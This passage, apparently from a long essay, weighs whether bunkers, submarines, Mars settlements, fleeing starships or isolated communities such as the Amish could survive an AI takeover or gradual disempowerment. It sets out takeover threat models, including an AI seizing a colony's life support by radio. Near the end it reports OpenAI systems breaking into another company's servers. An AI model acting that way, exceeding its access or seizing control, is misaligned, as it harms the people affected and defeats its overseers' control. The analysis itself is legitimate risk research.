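Turchin and Green agree with Beckstead that a malicious superintelligence would always be "overkill", meaning a disaster too severe for refuges to help. Neither paper argues the point at length, and calling a disaster overkill partly assumes that refuges would fail. The stronger reasons to expect them to fail are that an AI in control of the world could search for refuges and would have no need to stop.

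A refuge is hard to keep secret. The American government hid a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier hotel until a journalist exposed it in 1992. Builders, suppliers and former staff all know something about a bunker, and a superintelligence could presumably piece such clues together far better than a reporter. Submarines are harder to find because they are designed to hide from human navies. But an AI with its own factories could build far more search vessels than any navy has, and it would not have to find the submarines quickly.

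Building more refuges would not necessarily solve this. If 50 refuges each had an independent 10% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. With a 1% chance each, it would still be about 40%. But one event could defeat all the refuges at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. If all 50 were submarines and an AI invented a way to detect submarines, it could use that method on every one, and their combined chance might be little better than that of a single submarine.

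The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) describes an extreme example in South Dakota, where Vivos has 575 bunkers. Each can hold 10 to 24 people, so the site has room for 5,750 to 13,800, which is above the forecasting tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors. But the bunkers are about 120 metres apart, so anyone who found one would find the others.

Using different kinds of refuge in different places would make them less likely to all fail for the same reason in most disasters. It would help much less if an AI made the whole surface of the Earth unlivable, because people in shelters, on islands and in submarines all eventually need the surface.

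An AI could outlast people in a refuge without ever searching for them. Turchin and Green think a submarine could survive a temporary rise in surface temperatures to between 50 and 70 °C, because the deep ocean would stay cold for years. The earlier waste-heat example ended within that range, at an average surface temperature of about 63 °C, but a machine economy would keep producing heat. Nearly all the warming in that example came in less than six years. A crew that dived when the warming became serious would need to return to port about five years later, when the surface would be close to its hottest and nobody would be left to repair the submarine.

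A refuge that needed nothing from the surface might avoid this deadline. Its occupants would have to make their own spare parts, replace their energy source and raise new generations of engineers, all without attracting attention. Even if they succeeded, a small yearly risk of failure would add up over the centuries. They could not safely reduce that risk by founding other settlements, because each one would be another place for a hostile AI to find.

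A refuge could still be useful during a takeover attempt if people elsewhere defeated the AI. The occupants would need to survive only the fighting, which might last weeks or years.

### What are people in the AI industry building?

Henry works at a small AI safety laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and thinks there is about a 50% chance that within a few years AI will become powerful enough to threaten everyone's survival. He wants the tent to protect his family from a deadly pathogen that an advanced AI creates or helps create. According to 不懂经, he later decided to buy land in California and build something more permanent.

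The same article describes Ulrik Horn, an entrepreneur in Stockholm who worries that AI could speed up dangerous biological research. His company, Fonix, sells ready-made biological shelters for $39,000 and has taken advance orders. A filtered shelter could help in the kind of disaster Horn and Henry are preparing for, but neither man's shelter would offer much protection against a superintelligence that had already taken control.

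The best-known remark about bunkers comes from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who reportedly told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, takes the quotation from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which The Atlantic excerpted. Sutskever connects the bunker with AGI in this remark but doesn't say what it would keep out. It could have been meant to protect against hostile governments or public unrest as easily as against the AI itself. Dupré doesn't report that anyone built it.

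Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has an underground space at his estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Exame puts its size at about 420 square metres and describes seven bedrooms, a kitchen, a machine room and a blast-resistant door. The whole estate cost an estimated $270 million. Zuckerberg has called the space a "little shelter" and denied that it is a doomsday bunker. Neither Exame nor Dupré quotes him giving AI as a reason for building it.

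Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and other supplies, as well as land in California he could fly to. Dupré presents these as preparations for a disaster caused by AI, but in the words she quotes, Altman only lists the supplies. More recently, according to Exame, Altman said that he has concrete basements that are heavily reinforced, and cited armed conflict as a reason to think more seriously about the subject.

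Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, once estimated that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some form of "apocalypse insurance". His estimate includes people who own a discreet house in another country, so it is a poor guide to how many have bunkers. Exame reports that he attributed the trend to political uncertainty and fear of a public backlash against concentrated wealth. A remote, secure house is a reasonable precaution against an angry crowd, so someone might own one without fearing AI.

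Some people outside the industry do cite an AI takeover as a reason to prepare. In *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI*, SurvivalBlog's founder imagines an AI seizing surveillance systems, banks and governments within days, and recommends moving to a farm with its own spring water. The farm could help if banks and power supplies failed, but he doesn't explain how it would stay beyond the reach of an AI that controlled most surveillance and could pressure local officials.

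AI companies are also studying less extreme emergencies. Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису*, a Russian summary of a report in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, describes companies modelling a cyberattack that would shut down finance, the internet, power stations and water supplies at the same time. Stored food and water would help, even without a bunker.

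## Would settling Mars or deep space put people out of reach?

Unlike a bunker, an island or a submarine, a town on Mars would be on a different planet from whatever its occupants were escaping. Elon Musk has aimed to build a self-sustaining colony there since he founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002. He describes it as a way for civilisation to survive if something terrible happens to Earth. The best-known objection is that AI would follow people to Mars.

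### Who said that AI would follow?

The objection goes back to 2012, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited SpaceX's factory. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes their conversation. Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

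In Isaacson's version, Hassabis names a new danger but doesn't say that Mars would fail to protect against it. The investor Peter Thiel, who says he helped arrange a meeting between Hassabis and Musk, gives a more direct version. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that each man claimed to be working on the most important project in the world, and that Hassabis then told Musk "my A.I. will be able to follow you to Mars". Hot Air's *Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Mars as the New Frontier* (2025) quotes the passage. Thiel called this the "rough conversation", so the wording may be his own. But Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk got warning AI could destroy Mars colony* (2023), citing Business Insider, had already reported that Hassabis told Musk in 2012 that his plan would not work because of AI.

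Musk continued to treat Mars as a refuge from AI for years afterwards. Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017) summarises a Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd in which Mars is a "bolt-hole" in case AI "goes rogue and turns on humanity". In March 2023 Musk speculated to Isaacson about how long people had to build a colony before an AI disaster, and said getting to Mars was "now far more pressing".

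Thiel claims that Musk stopped believing in Mars in 2024. UnHerd (2025) quotes Thiel saying Musk realised that "the socialist US government, the woke AI" would follow settlers there. The evidence is thin. Thiel had told Musk that he wanted to leave the United States if Donald Trump lost the election, and Musk replied that there was "nowhere to go". Thiel worked out what this implied about Mars two hours later. Douthat objected that Musk might still believe in Mars but have decided to win some political battles first. Even if Thiel is right, the worry about a "woke AI" is political, and is little evidence of whether settlers could survive an AI that tried to kill them.

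In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk why a rogue Grok, the AI made by Musk's company xAI, would not follow people to Mars. "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about", Musk replied. He said that what matters is for intelligence and consciousness to spread, that most intelligence will be artificial, and that he wants humans to be "along for the ride". He thinks it would be foolish to assume that people could control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. He hopes that an AI built to understand the universe would keep humans because they are more interesting than rocks. This argument is about the AI's motives, so it would apply equally to people who stayed on Earth.

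Musk has also proposed storing copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge* reports that he had in mind natural disasters, nuclear war and a superintelligence that destroys "all, or almost all" of humanity. An archive needs no air or food, so it would be far easier to maintain than a town. It could help people rebuild, but only if some survived and could reach it.

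### When does spreading out help?

Suppose people live in *n* separate settlements, and each has a probability *q* of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is *q*ⁿ. With *q* at 50%, the chance that ten settlements all fail is about 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that there is also a probability *c* of a single event that destroys every settlement at once. The total chance of losing them all becomes

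*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

The first term is the chance of the shared disaster, and the second is the chance that it doesn't happen but every settlement fails for its own reasons. Adding settlements shrinks only the second term. The table shows the chance of losing everyone for three values of *c*, with *q* fixed at 50%.

| Settlements | No common cause | *c* = 20% | *c* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
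| 2 | 25% | 40% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 22.5% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.08% | 90.01% |

If there is a 20% chance that a single cause destroys every settlement, adding a second settlement cuts the risk by 20 percentage points, but going from ten settlements to twenty cuts it by less than a tenth of a point. If that chance is 90%, even the second settlement reduces the risk very little.

The same formula applies to dispersal on Earth. In the earlier example of fifty independent refuges, the chance that at least one survived was 99.5%. If there were an even chance that an AI had a way to defeat all fifty, that figure would drop to just under 50%.

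Mars makes sense as a backup against disasters confined to one planet. A large enough asteroid could destroy every refuge on Earth but would not touch Mars, so a single town there might do more good than a hundred extra bunkers. Forecasters worry more about AI, however. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, the superforecasters' median chances of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to roughly 0.09%, against 0.38% for AI. A colony that protected people completely against the first three would still leave them exposed to the largest risk if AI could reach it.

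### Is AI a common cause?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that settling other planets helps only with risks that strike each planet separately. He counts misaligned AI among the few risks that are almost completely correlated across planets, so a disaster on one would probably mean a disaster on all.

There is a strong physical case that settling Mars would not put people out of an AI's reach. A ship takes about six months to get there, but a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes, depending on the planets' positions. An AI is software, so it can travel as a signal if a computer at the other end will run it. A Martian town would be full of computers, because machines would have to control its air, water, heat and power at all times. If an AI took over those computers, it could cut off the town's air, a danger that people on a Pacific island would not face.

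Settlers could partly guard against this by disconnecting their life support from every radio receiver and allowing only written messages that a person had read. But they would have to do this before they knew there was any danger, and they would lose most of the remote help a young colony would need from engineers on Earth. The precaution would also fail if the AI were already there. Patel assumed in his question to Musk that Grok would be aboard the ship, and SpaceX has no obvious reason to leave it behind. In a regulatory filing quoted in Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars*, the company lists a "truth-seeking artificial intelligence" alongside a Moon base and cities on other planets as parts of the same mission.

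Large amounts of AI may be in space well before large numbers of people are. Ma (2026) reports in Fortune that Musk predicts AI will mainly run in orbit by the beginning of the next decade because it will be much cheaper there. Musk also told Patel that he would like factories on the Moon to launch one to ten billion tonnes of solar-powered AI satellites into deep space each year. His predictions often come true late or not at all, but if even a small part of this one did, settlers leaving Earth would be moving towards AI systems.

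An AI might also make Mars uninhabitable without considering the people living there. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, as in Yudkowsky's example, both Mars and the Earth would go dark.

The forum post *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* argues that an AI might take the Earth apart for materials without feeling any hostility towards people, and that the best plan would then be to get as far away as possible, perhaps to Mars, and hope the AI found a better source of atoms before it arrived. The post doesn't estimate how much time this would gain. On SpaceX's planned routes, ships can leave for Mars only once every 26 months, so robots that had just missed a departure would still arrive within about 32 months. A superintelligence could probably build faster ships. A few years might be valuable if people on Earth were still fighting the AI and had some chance of winning, but of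 little use otherwise.

Mars would be more helpful in an attack by humans using AI. An epidemic on Earth could reach the settlers only by ship, and the six-month voyage would act as a quarantine. But a limited rogue-AI incident could be worse for them than for most people on Earth, because if launch sites were out of service for a few months, the settlers could miss an entire delivery.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney goes further than Ord, arguing in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely, partly because governments would find it harder to restrain dangerous technology in distant settlements. For AI, expansion would mean more places where somebody could build a misaligned superintelligence. If each settlement had an independent 5% chance of building one, and any such machine could reach all the others, the risk would rise from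 5% with one settlement to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with ten. Colonies might reduce this risk by agreeing on common rules. Some might also be too small to build advanced AI, though they would then probably be too small to survive alone.

### How long before Mars could survive alone?

A Mars settlement would be a refuge only once its people could live indefinitely without further deliveries from Earth, because it would have to survive after Earth was lost.

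A Truthdig polemic against Musk concludes that no biological human could ever colonise Mars, and that any colonies there would belong to machines. It draws on the astrophysicist Adam Becker, who lists strong radiation and weak gravity among the dangers. Toxic salts called perchlorates contaminate the soil and water. The average temperature is about −62 °C, and the air is so thin that an exposed person would suffocate as their saliva boiled. The article adds that Mars today is less habitable than Earth was just after the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, because some mammals survived that.

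That conclusion is too strong. People already live for months in sealed submarines and space stations, and nothing in the list rules out doing the same on Mars with enough shielding and machinery, though nobody knows whether children could grow up healthy in gravity about 38% as strong as Earth's. The list does show how much equipment each settler would need to stay alive, and how many ways it could break.

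A colony would have to make its own replacements for all of that equipment. New Zealand has about five million people, good soil and breathable air, and Boyd and Wilson still found that it could break down quickly without imported components. A town on Mars would need at least the same range of industries, plus others to produce what New Zealand has naturally. Sustaining those industries would be much harder than having enough people to avoid inbreeding.

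Computer chips would probably be among the last things a colony learned to make. Musk told Patel that factories on the Moon could produce solar cells and radiators from local materials, while chips could come from Earth because they are light. For the same reason, a colony might be able to store decades' worth of chips, but it would still have to learn to make its own before they ran out.

Musk has often been wrong about how soon any of this will happen. *Elon Musk Postpones Mars Plans in Favor of Building “Moon City”* (Schneid, 2026) lists his predictions. In 2016 he announced plans for a city of at least a million people and estimated that the first crew could travel to Mars in 2024. In 2020 he was "highly confident" that SpaceX would land people there by 2026. In March 2025 he said that human landings might begin in 2029, though 2031 was more likely. Between 2016 and 2025, his estimate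 of the wait for a first crew fell only from about eight years to about six.

Then, in February 2026, he announced that SpaceX was concentrating on a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thinks it could build in less than ten years. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, so engineers could learn from their mistakes much faster than on Mars. The Independent reports that SpaceX still intends to start on a Mars city within five to seven years. The Moon is a sensible place to practise, but it is an even worse refuge from AI than Mars because a radio signal reaches it in 1.3 seconds.

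In September 2025 Musk said that a self-sustaining colony on Mars was possible within 30 years. Ships would have about 14 chances to leave in that time. To move a million people, SpaceX would have to send more than 70,000 people each time, which would take over 700 ships if each carried 100. Births on Mars would reduce the number of people who had to travel, and a smaller settlement might be enough, but nobody has yet sent a person to Mars.

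Musk also told Patel that AI might exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in five or six years, which would be 2031 or 2032. By his dates, such AI would arrive more than 20 years before the colony could manage without Earth. His AI forecast may be much too early, but his Mars forecasts have a poor record too. Mars could serve as a backup only if AI progress were far slower than he expects, or if governments held it back for decades.

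Capable robots could speed up construction enormously, but a colony would then depend on AI in another way. To make everything it needed with a small population, it would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories with hardly any human workers. A misaligned AI trying to do without humans would face much the same problem, so solving it for the settlers would also solve it for the AI. The settlers could avoid this dependence by doing the work themselves, but that would take far longer.

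### Could a ship outrun it?

People might instead leave the solar system. Suppose a ship travels at 10% of the speed of light and sets out 50 years before an AI decides to chase it. By then the ship is 5 light years away, a little farther than the nearest star other than the Sun.

If the ship's speed is *v*, its head start is *T* years and the pursuer's speed is *u*, then the pursuer catches up when both have covered the same distance, so *ut* = *v*(*T* + *t*). The chase therefore lasts

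*t* = *vT* / (*u* − *v*)

A pursuer travelling at 50% of light speed needs 5 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5, years to catch the ship. The table adds two faster pursuers. It leaves out the time pursuers need to accelerate, and applies only if they know where the ship is.

| Pursuer's speed (share of light speed) | Length of the chase | Distance from the Sun when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 years | 6.3 light years |
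| 80% | 7.1 years | 5.7 light years |
| 99% | 5.6 years | 5.6 light years |

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg considered these three speeds in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a paper on how a civilisation might spread between galaxies. They imagined an industry that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and uses the energy to launch small self-copying probes. The probes would need fuel only to slow down at their destination. The paper shows that such speeds are compatible with known physics, but it is far from a working design.

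Escape would be a much harder engineering problem than pursuit, because the escape ship would have to carry people. A ship of 10,000 tonnes, a little over half the weight of an Ohio-class submarine, would need about 4.5 × 10²¹ joules to reach 10% of light speed. That is about seven and a half years of the world's present energy supply, even if none were wasted. A one-tonne pursuing probe could reach 50% of light speed with about eight and a half days' supply.

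Present spacecraft are far slower than either. Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977, is moving at about 17 kilometres a second, or less than 0.006% of light speed. If a ship fled at that speed for 50 years, a pursuer travelling at half the speed of light would then catch it in about two days.

Stopping somewhere would make the fugitives easier to find. Their ship could reach the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, about 4.2 light years away, after 42 years. The AI would not yet have set out, but it would arrive about 16 years after the settlers. It would not need to know which star they had chosen, because it could send a probe to each of the few dozen star systems within 15 light years. A ship that kept going and changed course after switching off its engines would be harder to find, but its people would have to live between the stars with no sunlight and only the raw materials they had brought.

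The AI might overtake fleeing people without looking for them. If it wanted to use the resources of other stars, it would send probes in every direction, and probes travelling at 50% of light speed would reach any destination a slower ship could choose.

*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* suggests another way to flee, by uploading a person's mind and transmitting it towards a habitable planet. No pursuer could overtake the signal, because nothing can travel faster than light. But someone would first have to send a receiver at the speed of an ordinary ship and keep it working and undiscovered until the signal arrived. Nobody can currently upload a human mind, either.

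Fleeing could work against an AI that never learned of the ship, or that stopped expanding before it reached the ship. Otherwise, the ship would have to be nearly as fast as anything that could follow it. A ship travelling at 99% of light speed with a 50-year lead would stay ahead of a pursuer at 99.9% for 5,500 years, but getting 10,000 tonnes up to 99% would take about 9,000 years of the world's current energy supply. The people aboard would also have to keep their ship running for generations without a dangerous AI of their own. And they would have to leave early enough, which for a 50-year lead on a superintelligence that appeared in the 2030s would have meant leaving in the 1980s.

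## Could a community stay outside an economy or a state run by AI?

Bunkers, islands and spaceships protect people from physical dangers, but a gradual loss of control to AI might not involve any. People who wanted to live outside an economy or state run by AI would need land, an income and neighbours willing to leave them alone. Some communities already live apart from the modern economy, and their history gives some idea of how well opting out might work.

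### Why do institutions serve people at all?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a larger reason is that none of these systems can run without people. This is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people to run it.

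In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms produce coffee and houses because people spend their wages on them. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, people would lose most of those wages. Firms would increasingly serve whoever still had money, which might include other firms' AI systems. A company that insisted on close human oversight would probably lose business to competitors that didn't.

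Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to carry out orders as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their revenue from sources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. If it also had automated police and soldiers, it would no longer have to fear that its forces would refuse an order.

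Ideas have always depended on people too, because only people could pass them on. A belief that ruined its followers usually died out with them. AI systems could write, spread and discuss ideas among themselves, so a belief that was disastrous for people could keep spreading.

People might try to use one of these systems to correct another, but this could backfire. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Its citizens would then depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer need their taxes. The companies could also spend their profits lobbying for more automation.

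Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable or even rich, but their share of wealth and influence keeps shrinking. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and energy. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a much bleaker forecast by Andrew Critch, but don't adopt it. His personal estimate is a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth in a way that leads to extinction, as industries become able to sustain one another without human workers or customers.

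### What would a community still need from outside?

The Amish are Christian communities, mainly in the United States, that travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology. Penn State Extension's *Working with Plain Sect Growers* reports that about 411,000 Amish and conservative Mennonites, a related group, live in 662 communities. They want to be "set apart" from the modern world, but they differ over which technologies to accept.

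The Amish need more land each generation. According to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2025*, Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of them join the church as adults. That is about 4.25 new members for every two parents, so the population roughly doubles each generation. Families start new settlements partly to get fertile land at reasonable prices.

Rising land prices have already forced out some Amish and Mennonites. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that prices in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had more than doubled in eight years, and that some had given up farming or left the area. If an AI-run economy doubled every year, as in Binder's estimate, and land prices kept pace, land would cost 256 times as much after eight years. Families who left Lancaster County could look for cheaper land elsewhere, but in an AI-run economy, AI companies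 might be bidding for that land too. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same competition for energy and raw materials.

Already owning land would help a community, but taxes could still drive it off. A 1% land tax on a farm worth $1 million is $10,000 a year. If the land became 100 times as valuable, the tax would rise to $1 million a year, though the farm would produce no more food. Most American states avoid this problem by taxing farmland according to what it can earn as a farm. Amish farmers benefit from that rule, but they could not stop a legislature from repealing it.

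The Amish also trade with everyone else. They buy tools, cloth and medicine from outside. In 1993 about three million tourists a year were visiting Lancaster County, many of them to buy quilts, furniture or food. Those customers would disappear if people outside lost their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that markets might also stop supplying some necessities because firms could earn more by serving AI systems. A community could make more of its own goods, but it would struggle to provide hospital care itself.

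Finally, a community must be able to defend its rights. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may come to need AI to take part in some areas of life, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts. If AI systems wrote the laws and argued the cases, a community that refused to use AI might be unable to defend its claim to its land.

### Who protects the people who live apart today?

The Amish keep their way of life partly through their own discipline and partly through legal exemptions. In 1961 American tax officials seized an Amish farmer's horses because he refused to pay into Social Security, the public pension system. Congress exempted the Amish in 1965. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about age 14. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) lists suitable governments and public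 services among the reasons for choosing a place to settle.

Some peoples live in much greater isolation. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal, drive visitors away with bows and arrows, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary. These weapons would not stop a modern navy, but India protects the Sentinelese by forbidding anyone to go within five nautical miles of the island. Other peoples of the same archipelago had no such protection when the British colonised it in 1858. Disease and violence reduced one group, the Great Andamanese, from several thousand people to a few dozen.

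In Brazil, officials believe that ranchers and miners killed everyone in one group except a man who became known as the "Man of the Hole" because of the pits he dug. The government closed off his patch of forest only after the others were dead, and he lived there alone until he died in 2022.

These cases give some hope because they show that a powerful state can leave a small community alone for decades at little expense. But the states that did so had courts, voters and officials who cared about the outcome. Protection has also tended to fail where outsiders wanted the land for ranching, mining or timber, and an economy that doubled every year could soon make almost any land worth taking.

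Kulveit and colleagues use the example of Indigenous peoples in North America to illustrate a milder future. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors, yet their cultures remain marginal within the countries around them. Human culture as a whole might likewise flourish while having very little influence over the world.

### What if there were nowhere to emigrate to?

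A community could also lose its independence to a regime that used AI to stay in power. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, the economist Bryan Caplan examined how long such a regime could last if it were totalitarian, meaning that it tried to control almost every part of life.

Caplan argues that their own failures did not bring down these governments. Communist rule in the Soviet Union and China was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. It softened after they died because their successors were less willing to accept such suffering and could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent such comparisons by isolating itself, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually lose a war to them.

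A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better-run country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it. Caplan thinks the remaining danger to the regime would be a secret sceptic rising to the top. He speculates that brain scans might expose such people, or that medicine might keep the original ruler alive.

AI could solve the succession problem more directly. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe an institution that stores a detailed digital record of its aims, which could be kind or harmful, and uses AI systems to carry them out. Digital copies need not fade or change, so the institution could keep many of them in different places and replace any system that drifted from the original. They conclude that it could probably pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps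 trillions, if it began with enough power to defend itself against every outside threat. They argue that this is technically feasible, but don't claim that anyone will do it.

People could not opt out of a world regime by moving away. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, makes this objection to world government in general, that people harmed by it could not "vote with their feet". The Amish owe their survival to emigration. Their church began in Europe in the 1690s, and many members moved to Pennsylvania, where they found religious tolerance and cheap land. Those who stayed behind gradually merged with other churches, and the last Amish congregation in Europe disappeared in 1937.

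Emigration might become less useful long before there was a world government. Today, a country that drives people away loses workers and taxpayers to the country that takes them in. If machines did the work and their output funded the government, countries would have little reason to treat people better to keep them, or to admit people who left elsewhere.

A permanent world regime would be hard to establish. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that it would have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competitors, internal resistance and social change. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan repeats his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He acknowledges that the estimate involves guesswork. It also takes little account of AI, which he lists in the same post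 among the dangers that did not scare him.

Caplan's greater worry is that fear of some other catastrophe might persuade countries to unite under one government. This is awkward for anyone who wants a worldwide ban on dangerous AI. Countries could agree to a ban without merging, but the body enforcing it would need some power over all of them.

### Would owning capital be enough?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, raises a strong objection to the paper's economic argument. People who lost their wages could still own the companies, machines and land. Unless the law allowed AI systems to own property, all the income would go to human owners, who could have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, because anyone could copy them. Governments could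 also tax that pay at more than 50% and give the money to people.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from the Industrial Revolution, when English aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the advantages. David Duvenaud, a co-author, used the same example in an interview published by Wilbin. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. They didn't starve, though, so the example is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

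People could still go between the community and the AI-run economy if they needed something scarce. Suppose the economy doubles every year for ten years, land prices rise with it, and the prices of manufactured goods stay the same. The table compares what a household could buy after those ten years with what it can buy now.

| Yearly growth in the household's wealth | Manufactured goods it could buy | Land it could buy |
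|---|---|---|
| 0% | The same as now | 0.1% of today's amount |
| 40% | 29 times as much | 2.8% |
| 80% | 357 times as much | 35% |
| 100% | 1,024 times as much | The same as now |

A household whose wealth grew by 40% a year could easily afford goods in shops but would struggle to buy land. A community that already owned its land would be better off, since it could sell one field and live on the money for years. But to keep up with the economy, it would probably have to invest in the AI companies it was trying to avoid. Most people also own very little capital, and according to the notes, wealth would become highly concentrated.

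This concentration of power is the critic's main alternative to the thesis. In the notes, the critic asks how heads of government and of AI companies would lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them. These leaders are few, so they could probably coordinate. The critic guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than a future in which all humans lose control even though researchers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI.

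I think the objection succeeds against the claim that everyone would lose control, but it offers much less comfort to a community living apart.

A few dozen human rulers who didn't need the community's work or taxes could take its land as easily as machines could. But they might at least be shamed or persuaded, and others would eventually replace them unless medicine kept them alive indefinitely.

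### Could laws or rival powers keep a place open?

A government could set aside reserves for people who wanted to live without AI, as India has done for the Sentinelese. While people still controlled the government, it might use the methods in *AGI and Lock-In* to make the reserves last, with AI systems enforcing the boundaries for as long as those systems ran. The residents would have to trust the systems completely, since they could not enforce the boundaries themselves.

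Rivalry between powerful countries could also help some communities stay outside. Caplan argues that the more independent countries there are, the more likely it is that one will become freer and make the others look bad. A few equally oppressive states would offer no escape, and he thinks they could be almost as stable as a single one. But competition also pushes countries to automate. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries gave up AI's economic benefits to protect their people's influence, the countries whose people had the least influence might end up with the strongest economies.

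In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, and so depict "a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". He expects people to organise against AI, and different political systems to adopt it at different speeds. Some trends might stall or reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail once governments have automated their police and no longer need workers. Jedlička's objection is stronger for the years before that, when strikes and elections would still work. Slow adoption of AI in some countries could give communities there decades longer, although he doesn't show that opposition would succeed.

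Communities that had already withdrawn would contribute little to that opposition. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future its author finds more plausible, in which people who distrust AI use it less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In that future, the Amish could keep their farms only if enough outsiders still had the power to protect them and wanted to use it.

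## Would there be a warning, and could it be used?

Most of the survival strategies described so far work only if people learn of the danger in time. A family has to be inside its shelter before a disease arrives, and workers who want to stop an AI have to walk out while it still needs them.

A warning helps only if a sign appears, enough people agree on what it means, and there is still time to act. Even clear signs don't help if people misread them. In 2026, staff at OpenAI noticed unauthorised behaviour by the company's AI systems more than six weeks before those systems broke into another company's servers.

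### Why smoke is not enough

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. Eight groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Five groups did nothing about the smoke, even when they began to cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

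If three students had each responded independently and as often as a lone student, at least one would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but somebody responded in only three groups out of eight. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless, so everyone tries to seem calm while watching the others, who are doing the same.

A fire alarm solves this problem because people know that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment, even though the alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky argues that AGI will never have such an alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign short of AGI itself. When the program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, for example, people could conclude either that AI was becoming more general or that Go was easier than they had thought.

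He adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one.

A reader of the essay compares the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. Before every roll, the expected wait is 20 rolls, even when the next roll will be the last. Similarly, a forecaster could make a sensible estimate of the time until AGI that never gets shorter until AGI arrives. The comparison is too pessimistic because researchers can measure what each new AI system does. However, they don't know how many more advances AGI requires.

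The *October 2017 Newsletter* from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, quotes his conclusion that people who don't act while things are still uncertain will "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

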